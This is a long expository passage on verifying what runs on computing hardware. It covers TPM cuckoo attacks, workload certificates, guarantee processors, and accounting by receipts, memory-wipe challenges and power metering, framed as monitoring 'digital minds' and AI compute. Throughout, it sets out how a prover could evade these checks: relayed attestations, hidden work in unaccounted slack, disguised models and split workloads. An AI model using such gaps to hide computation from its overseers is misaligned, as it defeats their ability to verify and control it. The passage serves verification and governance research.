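Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, studied the trusted platform module (TPM), a cheap security chip in ordinary computers that holds a key and measurement registers. The chip's manufacturer issues a certificate for the key, but Parno observed that the certificate shows only that the key belongs to some TPM, not which one.

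Parno imagined a user, Alice, who is sure that nobody has physically tampered with her computer and wants to know whether its software is clean. She queries its TPM from a small device she trusts. Malicious software on the computer could forward her queries to a TPM in a machine the attacker owns. The replies would carry a valid signature and certificate, and would describe clean software. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

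Parno put Alice's reasoning into predicate logic. A TPM is trustworthy if it is in a physically secure computer and untrustworthy if it isn't. A computer is trustworthy exactly when its TPM is. The last rule is that if a computer reports that it contains a certain TPM, then it does. Alice's computer is physically secure and reports that it contains T, the attacker's TPM, so T and her computer are both trustworthy. But T is in the attacker's machine, which is not secure, so T is untrustworthy and so is any computer that contains it. Alice can therefore derive that her computer is trustworthy and that it is not. Parno blamed the rule that accepts a computer's report of which TPM it contains, since the other rules are inherent in the problem.

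Cutting the network connection does not fix this rule, because someone who owns the other TPM may be able to extract its key, and the software on Alice's computer could then answer without contacting anyone. Alice also could not rule out a distant TPM by requiring a quick answer, because TPMs in 2008 took half a second or more to sign, and light can circle the Earth about four times in half a second.

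Parno concluded that Alice needs an authentic channel to the TPM in front of her. A dedicated port wired straight to the TPM would be the most secure, but the whole industry would have to adopt it. The more practical choice was for the manufacturer to print a hash of the TPM's public key on the case, which Alice would type into her device. A third party could instead certify which TPM is in which machine, but it would first have to find this out by one of the other methods.

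A verifier of digital minds has a similar problem, except that the mind may own both machines. Suppose an inspector has visited machine A, and the verifier believes that the declared run kept A busy all day. If the signed record came from machine B, then A was free to run anything. Both machines contain genuine chips, so the manufacturer's certificate can't show which one signed the record. To tell them apart, the inspector can read A's public key through a trusted channel during the visit and enter it in a register. The verifier then accepts only records whose signatures match a registered key, so the joined statement is about one known chip for as long as the private key stays inside it.

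Registration reduces the mind's privacy. The TPM specification includes direct anonymous attestation, which shows that some TPM signed a message without revealing which one. A mind that wanted to hide its location would prefer this, but Parno notes that it still allows the cuckoo attack. A compromise might be to give each chip a fixed pseudonym, so that the verifier could match records to counters without learning any owner's name. The verifier would still need to know that no chip has two pseudonyms, and someone would need to know where each chip is so that an inspector could return to it.

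Later work tries to establish the missing facts without a visit to the machine. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), two protected programs on the same machine derive the same secret key from the hardware. One encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other must decrypt it, which fails if the request was forwarded to another machine. This shows that the same machine received the request and produced the evidence, but not where that machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses location by linking the report from a virtual machine to the measured boot of the cloud provider's own hardware. A client that trusts the provider can then confirm that its program runs in the provider's data centre. A mind that owns its hardware has no such provider to rely on.

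*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses timing instead. If a message takes time ρ to travel from a landmark to the chip and back, the chip is within a distance of

r = ½ρκc

where κc is the speed of the signal, usually about two thirds of the speed of light c in a vacuum. A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres. The host can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than the signal travels. Timing alone only locates whatever answered, which could be a relay, so the scheme adds a physical fingerprint of a chip enrolled earlier. The paper describes the result as suitable for cooperative hosts and not tamper-proof. The timing could show which country a mind is in, but distinguishing machine A from machine B in the next room would depend on the fingerprint.

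### Certificates for everything a chip does

Even on a registered chip with a counter, software can do work without signing anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines a way to close this gap with hardware-backed workload certificates. The central requirement is secure boot, which refuses to load software that lacks an approved signature, whereas measured boot only records what loads. If the chip can run only with approved system software, and that software certifies every job, then no job can run without a certificate.

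When the prover loads a job, it declares whether the job trains an AI model or uses one, and which parts of memory will hold the model, the training data and the users' data. The system software compares the declaration with the code and the data as the job runs. The software cannot treat whatever leaves the machine as the result, because the prover could encode a forbidden model in harmless-looking output. Either the software or the verifier, working inside an enclave, then tests whether the declared model and data have the required properties. Alternatively, the software can sign a log for the verifier to test later in a protected setting.

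To ensure that the prover hands over every certificate, the chip counts them in storage where the count can only go up, for example by burning one fuse at a time. The count includes certificates still in preparation, so the prover cannot hide a job by leaving it unfinished when the verifier asks. Another option is to compare the total work recorded on the certificates with the amount the chip could have done. Jobs often use many chips at once, so each chip must also check that the others in its group run the same protocol. Otherwise, an unmonitored chip could take over part of the job.

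The approved software must also stay in place between checks. Baker and colleagues suggest updating the firmware so that nobody can turn secure boot off, or adding a counter that advances with every clock cycle the chip spends without approved firmware. Verifiers could also send queries at random times and require quick answers, or use an electricity meter to confirm that the chip has stayed on.

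For a digital mind, the declaration would specify which part of memory holds the mind's state. The system software could check that this state changes as P requires, which would cover the mind's declared thinking. A second mind declared as something else would be harder to detect. Baker and colleagues list recognising disguised models and data as one of the scheme's unsolved problems, and a general-purpose mind would be at least as hard to recognise. On-chip monitoring can at least access the computation itself, whereas a power meter or network tap gives only indirect evidence. But this access also lets the monitoring software read all of the mind's thoughts, so the mind's privacy depends on the software releasing only the certificate. A zero-knowledge proof adds little privacy unless the mind can keep its trace from the monitor.

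### A second processor as witness

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the monitor off the main chip. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small guarantee processor, which observes what the chip does and signs claims about it. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger a wipe of the secret keys, and the processor can no longer sign anything. Every party could inspect the open-source design and would oversee the supply chain.

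Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour a version in which the guarantee processor controls the only path for data and instructions into the AI chip. The chip can then be a black box that nobody needs to trust. They contrast this with enclaves that only sign a record of the software they ran. Such records are hard to falsify, but the owner can still run other software without recording it.

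The guarantee processor must know what the chip is supposed to compute, and the owner can declare this in two ways. A static declaration gives the whole sequence of operations in advance, so the processor can check it against the rule before anything runs and then confirm that the chip follows it. This works when the sequence doesn't depend on the data. Otherwise the owner makes a dynamic declaration, announcing each operation as it happens, and the processor logs the operations and checks the log from time to time. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Dynamic declaration avoids this limit on static checking because the log contains only the operations that the program performed.

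Some digital minds might suit static declaration. If a brain emulator updates every simulated neuron at every time step, it performs the same operations whatever the mind is thinking. The toy mind is like this, since its program always adds an input to the current level. But its rule limits the value of the level, which depends on the inputs. A static declaration can therefore establish in advance that the machine will run only P, but not that distress will stay below 80. The guarantee processor would have to monitor the level, or the mind would have to prove afterwards that it stayed below 80.

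The guarantee processor can test whether the chip performs the declared operations by recomputing a random sample of them. Petrie and Aarne consider a processor with about 1/192 of the power of a current Nvidia chip, enough to repeat the work of one of its 192 main units. If the checks are independent and cover 1/192 of the operations, the processor would miss all of 1,000 false declarations with probability (1 − 1/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5 percent. It would miss a single false declaration 99.5 percent of the time. Sampling can therefore expose a long undeclared run but would probably miss one forbidden moment. A compliance proof for the whole trace avoids this weakness because it covers every step.

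The log for one mind would be small. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip starts about ten programs a second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe. This comes to less than a gigabyte a day for a mind on a single chip, compared with a gigabyte every second for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with a built-in guarantee processor would displace older ones at the frontier of AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. Because of this delay, they also consider replacing the network card, which already handles traffic between servers. A mind that fits on one server might send little over the network, but the card could also read the AI chip's memory directly. Petrie and Aarne caution that a sophisticated actor may be able to fake such readings when they pass through several components.

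### What the manufacturer's signature is worth

Asad and colleagues write that users of AMD's enclaves must trust AMD to have put no back door in the silicon, kept its root keys safe, written sound firmware and published authentic certificates. Users no longer have to trust the host's administrators and software, so the design replaces trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one".

The design also assumes that whoever holds the running machine will not physically attack it. A cloud customer therefore has to trust the company not to attack the hardware, even while distrusting it as the software's administrator. If a mind owns its hardware, the assumption amounts to trusting the prover. Researchers with physical possession of the hardware have defeated current enclaves. Petrie and Aarne conclude that enclave-backed records are probably not secure against sophisticated actors with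 unrestricted physical access, though they may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat them would be hard to hide. They also think states could probably compromise the best tamper-proof enclosures available today.

The manufacturer needs no physical access to a chip to forge a report because, as Gloria Z points out, anyone who holds a chip's key or can certify new keys can produce valid reports about any software. A government that controls the manufacturer could issue records falsely showing that a favoured mind ran under the rule, or that a disfavoured mind ran something forbidden. In the first case, the compliance proof would still establish that an obedient run exists, because its soundness doesn't depend on the chip, but the verifier could no longer be sure that the run took place.

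Baker and colleagues discuss how a verifier could check hardware from a designer it does not trust. The verifier could take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the result with the published design. It would also have to check that the design contains no back door and ensure that the designer could not sign new firmware, as it normally can. Scanning destroys the chip, so the verifier would have to draw conclusions about the chips in use from others in the same batch. If it found a flaw in the silicon, the only remedy might be to replace the chips. At $30,000 each, replacing four million would cost $120 billion.

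### The dispute over mutually trusted silicon

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, has published opposing views on whether this effort is worthwhile. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the institute's technical governance team, that researchers should largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states can both trust. One reason is that it is very hard to prove that a processor has no back door. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a circuit by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any component, and an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Another reason, he says, is that three decades of work on electronics for nuclear inspections produced nothing both sides could trust beyond extremely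 simple chips.

Cankaya proposes that each side use its own chips and trust only those. The verifier attaches devices to the cables of the prover's servers that send out only hashes of the traffic. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must bring the matching data into a sealed room inside its own facility. Each side's computer there repeats the declared work and screens it for violations, and a result leaves the room only if the two computers agree. Optical splitters, in which two glass fibres touch, give both sides a copy of everything that leaves. Both sides can inspect the splitters because they contain no logic. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed room once they become practical.

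This design ties evidence to a machine through a cable that an inspector has seen, and guards and cameras make sure nobody moves it. A compliance proof could refer to the hashes from that cable instead of to a chip's signature, so the verifier would not need to trust the manufacturer of the chip under inspection. But the method relies on work producing traffic. An AI service that answers questions all day produces plenty, whereas a mind could think for hours and send nothing. Cankaya suggests challenges to the server's memory as an optional second source of evidence, which would matter more for such a mind. The design also assumes that each side can make its own chips or has an ally who can. A state may be able to do this, but a digital mind probably could not, and it would have to trust whoever made the chips it runs on.

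Gloria Z favors enclaves largely because of commercial demand for them. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use them to process AI requests privately, and a customer's device checks the attestation before sending any data. Companies therefore have a financial reason to fix many of the problems that a verifier would face. Enclaves are also practical now, whereas she estimates that zero-knowledge proofs make AI models run several orders of magnitude slower. She points to projects such as OpenTitan, which publishes an open design for a root of trust, as a way to reduce the need to trust manufacturers.

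She agrees with Cankaya about much of the difficulty. She considers the manufacturer's control of the keys the biggest open question and expects companies to gain little from defending against states. They disagree about whether open designs can eventually earn enough trust. The guarantee processor is a test case for this disagreement, because it would be much simpler than an AI chip but, as a general-purpose computer, still more complex than anything Cankaya thinks inspectors have verified.

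Cankaya's argument rests partly on urgency, since he wants a system that states could install within weeks or months. Urgency matters less in a legal order for digital minds, which might have decades to develop open hardware, but his doubts about proving that a chip has no back door would remain. His alternative also needs guards, cameras and a sealed room at every site. A data centre with thousands of minds may be able to afford these, but a mind that lives alone on one chip could hardly afford them. Such a mind would probably have to rely on an enclave and its manufacturer, or move into a guarded building.

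## Accounting for a machine's whole capacity

A registered chip can sign a record of every run it declares, but the record doesn't show whether the chip also did work it never signed for. Because a chip can do only so much computation in a day, the verifier can rule out undeclared work by confirming that the declared runs used all of that capacity.

### Receipts that add up

Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the guarantee processor, make this argument for AI chips. The processor would issue a signed receipt for each piece of work, recording which data the chip processed and how. Other processors could then combine receipts. If chips A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a result, a combined receipt could show the total, X + Y + Z, or only that the total was below some limit, while keeping the details private.

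With compute accounting, an AI developer could show that it had not trained a forbidden model. It would collect receipts for everything its data centres had run, then show that none of this work contributed to such a model and that the operations added up to the data centres' total capacity. If some chips had stood idle, the guarantee processor could confirm that too.

Applied to one machine over one day, the argument has three premises:

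1. The machine could perform at most C operations that day.
2. It carried out all the declared work that day.
3. It could not have carried out the declared work in fewer than m operations.

At most C − m operations therefore went to anything else, so the slack is σ = C − m. The argument still relies on the negative claims that the machine is not faster than stated and that no method does the same work in fewer operations. But these claims concern a chip that an inspector can examine and a program that both sides can study, so they are easier to test than a claim about everything the machine's owner did on a given day.

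The capacity C depends on the chip's design, and the manufacturer's figure may not be reliable if the manufacturer is colluding with the owner. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with one whose speed is known, or scanning the circuits of a sample of chips. Throughput also varies slightly in use, even if the manufacturer's figure is accurate. They cite Meta's observation that its chips' throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day while it trained its Llama 3 models.

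A compliance proof alone does not show that the declared work ran, but a trusted chip's signature would. Without a trusted chip, the verifier can rerun a random sample of the work, as in Cankaya's system of network taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which develops such a tap, points out that enough successful reruns would also be evidence against hidden work, because the machines would have had no time or free resources for it.

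If 1 percent of the declared work never ran, there is about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that 300 random checks would all miss it. The verifier therefore has to add roughly 1 percent of capacity to the slack or run more checks.

A receipt might also misdescribe work that did run. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip has little information about where its inputs come from or how others use its outputs, so it cannot detect that it is running one module of a larger system. A mind that ran in pieces on several machines might leave only innocuous receipts. Petrie and colleagues also leave open how to count computation done elsewhere and brought in as data, though they expect a solution.

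The premise about how much computation the declared work needs is the hardest to establish, because mathematicians can seldom prove that a calculation has no faster method. Much of the work in AI consists of multiplying tables of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of the obvious eight, and the saving grows with the size of the tables. An owner who knows a faster method than the verifier does can finish the declared work early and use the remaining time for something else.

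### A site of 1,000 chips

Suppose a site has 1,000 chips, each able to perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In a day the site can perform

1,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 2.7 × 10²²

operations. The minds living there hand over receipts for 2.4 × 10²², and the verifier accepts that the work ran and could not have cost less. About 3 × 10²¹ operations remain, or 3.4 × 10¹⁶ a second. On Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for one mind, the site had room for about 34 undeclared minds at human speed. On his low estimate it had room for about 3,400, and on his high estimate for one mind thinking at a third of human speed.

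These receipts cover 89 percent of capacity, which few real machines would match. A chip's arithmetic units spend much of their time idle, waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips use anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of their peak speed, depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the code. Training commonly reaches around half. If the verifier counts operations against peak speed, a site that runs all day and reports its work honestly will still have a large share of its capacity unaccounted for.

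| Share of peak speed the declared work reaches | Operations left over in a day | Undeclared minds at 10¹⁵ operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 31 |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10²² | 156 |
| 20% | 2.2 × 10²² | 250 |
| 1% | 2.7 × 10²² | 309 |

The last column is an upper bound, probably a loose one. If the declared work keeps the connection to memory busy, a hidden mind would have to wait for the same connection. But a verifier who cannot see the hidden program cannot assume that the program needs that connection much.

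Baker and colleagues therefore describe a version that counts chip-hours and assumes that the owner ran the declared work efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Here utilisation is the share of peak speed that the verifier believes the work can reach. Each chip in the example has a peak of 1.12 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If the site declares 1.35 × 10²² operations and the verifier puts utilisation at 50 percent, the formula gives about 24,000 chip-hours. That is the total for 1,000 chips running all day, so the slack appears to be zero.

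The spare capacity is zero only if the owner cannot exceed 50 percent utilisation. An owner who reaches 60 percent finishes the same work in 20,000 chip-hours instead of 24,000, and the other 4,000 could run 31 minds at that utilisation. If the verifier assumes 60 percent to guard against this, an honest owner who reaches only 50 percent cannot account for 4,000 chip-hours and looks the same as one hiding 31 minds. Baker and colleagues would narrow the gap by estimating the best utilisation achievable in practice, offering less skilled owners technical help, and watching for changes in the hardware's physical behaviour, such as its power draw.

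Repeated operations complicate the count further. AI training often recalculates an intermediate result because fetching a stored copy would take longer, so the chip performs more operations than the job needs. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier cap the ratio of operations performed to operations needed. Banning repetition altogether would make training much less efficient, though it would have little effect on efficiency when a finished model is only answering questions.

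Brain emulation could involve far more repetition than this. A receipt for Izhikevich's simulation would include all the work of regenerating anatomy, which it did to save memory, but an owner with more memory could store the anatomy instead. So the verifier can't work out the least computation a job needs without knowing how much free memory the machine has.

These uncertainties matter less in arms control than they would under rules for minds. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe compute accounting as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The violation they have in mind is a large training run, so a site could leave many chip-hours unexplained and still pass. Even so, they call the argument "non-trivial" for most ways of identifying what chips are doing.

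### Filling the memory

Memory also limits the number of hidden minds, because even a slow mind has to store its whole state. If a verifier leaves σ operations a second and μ bytes of memory unaccounted for, and a mind needs at least c operations a second and s bytes, then the number of hidden minds thinking at full speed is at most the smaller of σ/c and μ/s. In the example, the unaccounted computation is enough for 34 minds, but the site could hide none if it had no room to store even one.

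Memory is also easier to account for than computation, because the verifier can fill it with data that has a provable minimum size, and computation has no filler with such a guarantee. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ descriptions shorter than n − k bits, so the chance that a given method compresses a random string by more than k bits is below 2⁻ᵏ. A machine that stores a long random string therefore has to use about as much memory as the string's length, whatever software its owner has written.

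*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) turned this idea into a protocol for cheap devices, such as sensors, that might carry malware. The verifier sends as many random bits as the device has writable memory. The device stores them all and only then sends them back. If it keeps k bits of its memory for something else, it can return the whole string correctly with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. The verifier never learns whether the device was infected, but after a successful test none of the device's old contents remain. The guarantee needs no cryptographic assumptions, but it does require that the owner has not added memory and that the device gets no outside help during the test.

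Isolation is hard to arrange for a device with a radio, or for a server whose whole purpose is to exchange data. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), a survey with tests, reports that every software-based protocol until 2019 assumed isolation, and that the first protocols with provable security bounds that don't require it appeared in 2024. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) introduced these protocols. They let the device communicate with a helper, provided the helper is farther from the verifier than the device is. After the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen blocks, one at a time, and times each answer, because an answer from the helper would arrive too late.

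Suppose a machine keeps 1 percent of its memory for something else. Each challenge has a 99 percent chance of landing on a block that the machine does hold, so the machine passes 1,000 challenges with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

If the machine holds back only 0.1 percent of its memory, it passes with probability 0.37, and the verifier needs 10,000 challenges to be about as sure as before. Large machines are easy to test because the number of challenges depends on the fraction held back and not on the size of the memory. But 1 percent of a rack with 500 terabytes of memory and disk is still 5 terabytes. Izhikevich's 10,000 terabytes of synapses would not fit in that space, but a more compact mind might.

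Sending a machine as much data as it can hold takes time, so two of the three protocols that Bursuc and colleagues designed send a short seed, from which the machine computes the filler itself. A machine could then keep only the seed and recompute each block when the verifier asks for it. To prevent this, they arrange the blocks in a graph, where each block's value is a hash of its own number and the values of the blocks before it:

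L(n) = H(n ∥ L(p₁) ∥ … ∥ L(pₖ))

Here p₁ to pₖ are the blocks that lead into block n. They choose the graph so that recomputing a missing block means working back through a long chain of others, which takes longer than the deadline allows. The guarantee now depends on how fast the hardware can compute hashes, and the proof assumes that the hash function is perfectly random. The guarantee covers all but a small proportion of the memory, whereas they note that an earlier graph-based protocol could prove the erasure of only 1/32 of it.

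### Memory challenges on AI servers

Most of this research concerned small devices, and the first tests on AI servers are recent. *Memory Wipes*, written by samdorey for the engineering company Amodo Design, describes using the graph method on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, where it wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached disk. The company then measured the method's speed on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. From this it estimates that wiping one server tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and could take more than 24 hours with them. A test disk that its maker rated at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed to an average of about 160 during a long write.

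Cankaya's estimates for a pod, a group of a few hundred AI chips, are similar, at tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the disks.

The deadline must be too short for a machine to recompute the filler or fetch it from a neighbouring machine. Amodo assumed a round trip of one millisecond, in which its processor could compute about 41,000 hashes, and built graphs in which recomputing a missing block takes at least 65,536. That rules out recomputation on that hardware, but not fetching, because by Cankaya's figures a server can retrieve data from another server's memory in 1 to 2 microseconds, hundreds of times faster than the deadline. The verifier would have to wipe all connected machines at once, as samdorey recommends, or disconnect them.

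A much tighter deadline might make this unnecessary. A server reads its own main memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, and the timing noise on a well-tuned connection is tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds. Cankaya calculates that the delay from fetching data over the network would be about ten times the noise. The fastest disks take several microseconds, so the same deadline would also expose data that the machine had moved to disk.

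As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown this in practice. He lists other missing pieces, including a challenge protocol that would let a machine continue mostly normal work, measurements from different points in a network, and an estimate of how much spare capacity in flash storage cannot be wiped. Amodo expects less than a gigabyte of each system to remain unwiped, but it has yet to minimise the space taken by the software that runs the AI chips. The company has also not worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches.

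### What a full machine costs its occupant

Accounting works best on a machine that always runs at full capacity. A brain emulator that updates every neuron at every step has a constant workload, so its owner could buy just enough hardware for it. A mind that thinks hard for an hour and lightly for the rest of the day needs reserve capacity, and a verifier without a trusted chip can't tell idle reserve from undeclared work. The machine must therefore fill its spare capacity with work whose result the verifier can check and whose minimum computing requirements are known, and drop that work when the mind needs the capacity. If a mind used 30 percent of its machine on average, filler would take up the other 70 percent.

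Filler can help protect a mind's privacy. The times when a mind is busy may reveal something about its life, such as when it sleeps or what alarms it. On a saturated machine, the mind could prove in zero knowledge that every operation in the day's total was either filler or part of a run that obeyed the rule, without revealing how much was filler.

Making the proofs also takes computation. If proving takes 1,000 times as much work as thinking, in line with Gloria Z's estimate, and both happen on the same machine, thinking uses about 0.1 percent of the capacity. A verifier who accounts for 99 percent of the machine would then leave ten times as much capacity unaccounted for as the mind uses to think. Proving on another machine avoids this, but the mind would have to send its whole trace there.

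Memory is harder to keep in reserve than computing time. A mind can overwrite filler as soon as it needs the space, but restoring the guarantee afterwards requires refilling the space and answering new challenges, which Amodo estimates could take most of an hour for one tray. The memory that holds the mind can't serve as filler because its contents may be compressible. No general method can find the shortest description of a given piece of data, so the verifier can't tell how much space a compressed copy would free.

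The verifier can be sure what that part contains only after a complete wipe, which would erase the mind. Somebody would first have to copy the mind's state to another machine and keep it there for most of an hour, or for a day if the disks are included. The verifier would then have to account for that machine too, and make sure the copy did not run there or remain afterwards.

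## Accounting for computation by the energy it uses

Unlike wiping a machine's memory, metering its electricity lets a verifier check the machine without interrupting the mind running on it. Every operation on today's chips turns electricity into heat, so a machine that runs undeclared work uses more electricity than it would for the declared work alone.

The verifier can put its own meter on the cable that powers the machine. The host might tamper with the machine's internal counters of clock speed or memory traffic, but the meter's reading reaches the verifier without passing through any chip or program the host controls. Engineers could add such meters to existing data centres and protect them physically. Encryption doesn't hide work from the meter, because an encrypted mind still uses electricity.

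This accounting measures energy in joules, but the verifier needs to know the number of operations. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham worked out how well a verifier can infer that number from the energy used when the host controls everything except the meter.

### Why one reading fits many workloads

The wires and transistors of a chip hold electric charge, and each time a bit changes, the circuit charges or discharges some of them. The power this takes is

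αcV²f

where c is the capacitance of the whole circuit (how much charge it holds per volt), α is the fraction of it that switches on each tick of the clock, V is the voltage and f is the number of ticks a second. If the chip completes n operations per tick, it performs F = nf operations a second. Dividing the power by F gives the energy per operation:

r = αcV²/n

The clock speed has cancelled out. A chip that ticks twice as fast at the same voltage does twice as much work with twice as much power. Some power goes to leakage, cooling and other overhead that doesn't depend on the work. Calling this P₀, the total is

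P = rF + P₀

The meter measures P and the verifier wants to know F, but r and P₀ are also unknown. Suppose the overhead is 80 watts. A chip uses 200 watts for computing if it performs 100 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), or 200 trillion a second at 1 picojoule each. The meter reads 280 watts in both cases.

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much r can vary on an A100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. They had the chip multiply large tables of numbers in every combination of five number formats, two patterns of memory use and six kinds of data. The energy used per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25. The number format accounted for most of this, changing the energy by a factor of 13.5. The values of the data changed it by a factor of 1.88, because a circuit that keeps multiplying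 zeros flips few bits. The pattern of memory use changed it by only 4 percent, though the effect would probably be larger in a program that spent more of its time fetching data. The researchers could not control the voltage on their machine, and estimate from the physics that it could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

A mind's power draw depends slightly on the values it is processing, so a second-by-second record could reveal something about what it is thinking. This is a reason not to give the verifier such a record. The calculation that follows needs only the total energy for the whole period, so the meter could release one number a day.

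### The energy cap and the capacity cap

The calculation assumes that nobody can forge the meter's reading and that the declared work ran. A power meter can't confirm the second assumption, and some proofs can't either. Kimpson and colleagues cite a finding that a prover can pass some zero-knowledge proofs of AI inference while doing very little computation.

Let C be the number of operations the machine could perform during the period, as in the accounting by receipts, m the number declared and u the number undeclared. The total energy is

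E = r_d m + r_u u + E₀

where r_d and r_u are the average costs of a declared and an undeclared operation and E₀ is the overhead. The verifier knows only that r_d lies between r_low and r_high, that r_u is at least r_floor, and that the overhead lies in a range of width ΔE₀.

An honest machine could have used as much as r_high per declared operation, together with the highest possible overhead. The verifier therefore can't object to any total up to that amount. In the worst case, the declared work actually cost r_low per operation and the overhead was at its lowest, so the rest of the energy was available for undeclared work:

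u ≤ [ (r_high − r_low) m + ΔE₀ ] / r_floor

Writing h for the share of capacity that the declared work uses, h = m/C, and dividing by C gives the energy cap:

u/C ≤ sh + b

with s = (r_high − r_low)/r_floor and b = ΔE₀/(r_floor C). The cap rises with h because each additional declared operation adds to the verifier's uncertainty about what the declared work cost.

Undeclared work also has to fit in the time that the declared work leaves free, which is at most a share 1 − h of the period. If the undeclared work uses a number format that the chip processes γ times as fast as the declared one, the capacity cap is

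u/C ≤ γ(1 − h)

This cap falls with h. The undeclared work has to satisfy both, so the bound is whichever is smaller. Because the host decides how much work to declare, the verifier has to plan for the value of h that leaves the most room, which is the point where the two caps are equal. Setting sh + b equal to γ(1 − h) gives h = (γ − b)/(s + γ), and putting this back into the capacity cap gives

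β* = γ(s + b)/(s + γ)

The result is measured in machines. If β* is 0.5, the verifier cannot rule out undeclared work equal to half of what the machine could have done in the declared format. In the earlier notation, the slack is σ = β*C.

### The bound for an A100

Suppose the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit floating-point numbers, a common format in AI. On the A100, this work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation.

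To find the overhead, Kimpson and colleagues measured an idle chip's power draw in several conditions. It drew 62.9 watts before any program had started and 96.2 watts immediately after heavy work. They allowed for a 5 percent error in the meter, which widens the range to 41.2 watts.

The energy floor for undeclared work is the extra energy that one more operation uses. This was measured by adding increasing amounts of work to a window of fixed length and recording how the total energy grew. The format that used the least energy, 8-bit integers, took about 0.53 picojoules per added operation, with a lower confidence limit of 0.51. Dividing the total energy by the number of operations would have given a higher figure, because it includes overhead energy that the machine uses anyway, and would have made the bound look tighter than it is.

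The A100's published peak speeds are 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, so γ = 2. The other two inputs are

s = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 W / (0.51 × 10⁻¹² J × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 0.26

and the bound is

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42 percent of capacity. A machine running at twice the speed for the other 58 percent of the time can perform 1.16 machines' worth of operations, so the figure can exceed one.

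A meter helps most when the owner says that a machine was idle. With h = 0, the energy cap is 0.26 machines, compared with 2 from capacity alone. If declared work filled the chip at its peak speed, it would leave no time for anything else, and the meter would add nothing. Capacity accounting therefore suits a full machine and metering suits an idle one, while a mind that thinks intermittently falls between these cases.

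The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit because it assumes that every unknown takes its least favourable value at once, which may not be possible in a single run. It also uses published peak speeds. With the speeds their own programs reached, Kimpson and colleagues get 0.91. Their tests on pairs of runs matched in energy show that the true figure is at least 0.41. An energy meter can therefore miss at least 0.41 machines' worth of work, so it can't support a claim of coverage on its own.

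### Narrowing the bound

The bound gets lower if the verifier learns more or can justify assuming more. Each row of the table adds one condition to those above it. The last column shows how many A100s would have enough combined slack for one mind, using Carlsmith's central estimate that a mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Added condition | Input that changes | Bound, in machines | Chips per undeclared mind |
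|---|---|---|---|
| The meter is sound, and the declared work ran in its declared format | – | 1.16 | 3 |
| The verifier reruns the declared work and knows the clock speed and memory use of the original run | Range of declared cost, from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | 9 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much as a measured piece of a language model | Floor, from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | 45 |
| The overhead is that of a chip already in use | Range of overhead, from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | 54 |

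The verifier can rerun the declared work on its own hardware to measure the energy it uses, which narrows the wide range of possible values to the difference between two machines. Measurements on three other A100s agreed with the original to within 2 to 3 percent. Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap of 0.05 picojoules but have not measured how much larger it would be between different generations of chip. If it were 0.2 picojoules, the gap they use for chips from different manufacturers, the bound would be about 0.54.

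A rerun is of little use unless the verifier also knows the clock speed of the original run, because the voltage follows the clock and changes the energy each operation uses. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. The chip could sign a report of its own clock, the site could lock the clock as a matter of policy, or an antenna beside the rack could measure it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. None of these methods is ready for use, so 0.34 and the figures below it describe what a future verifier could do.

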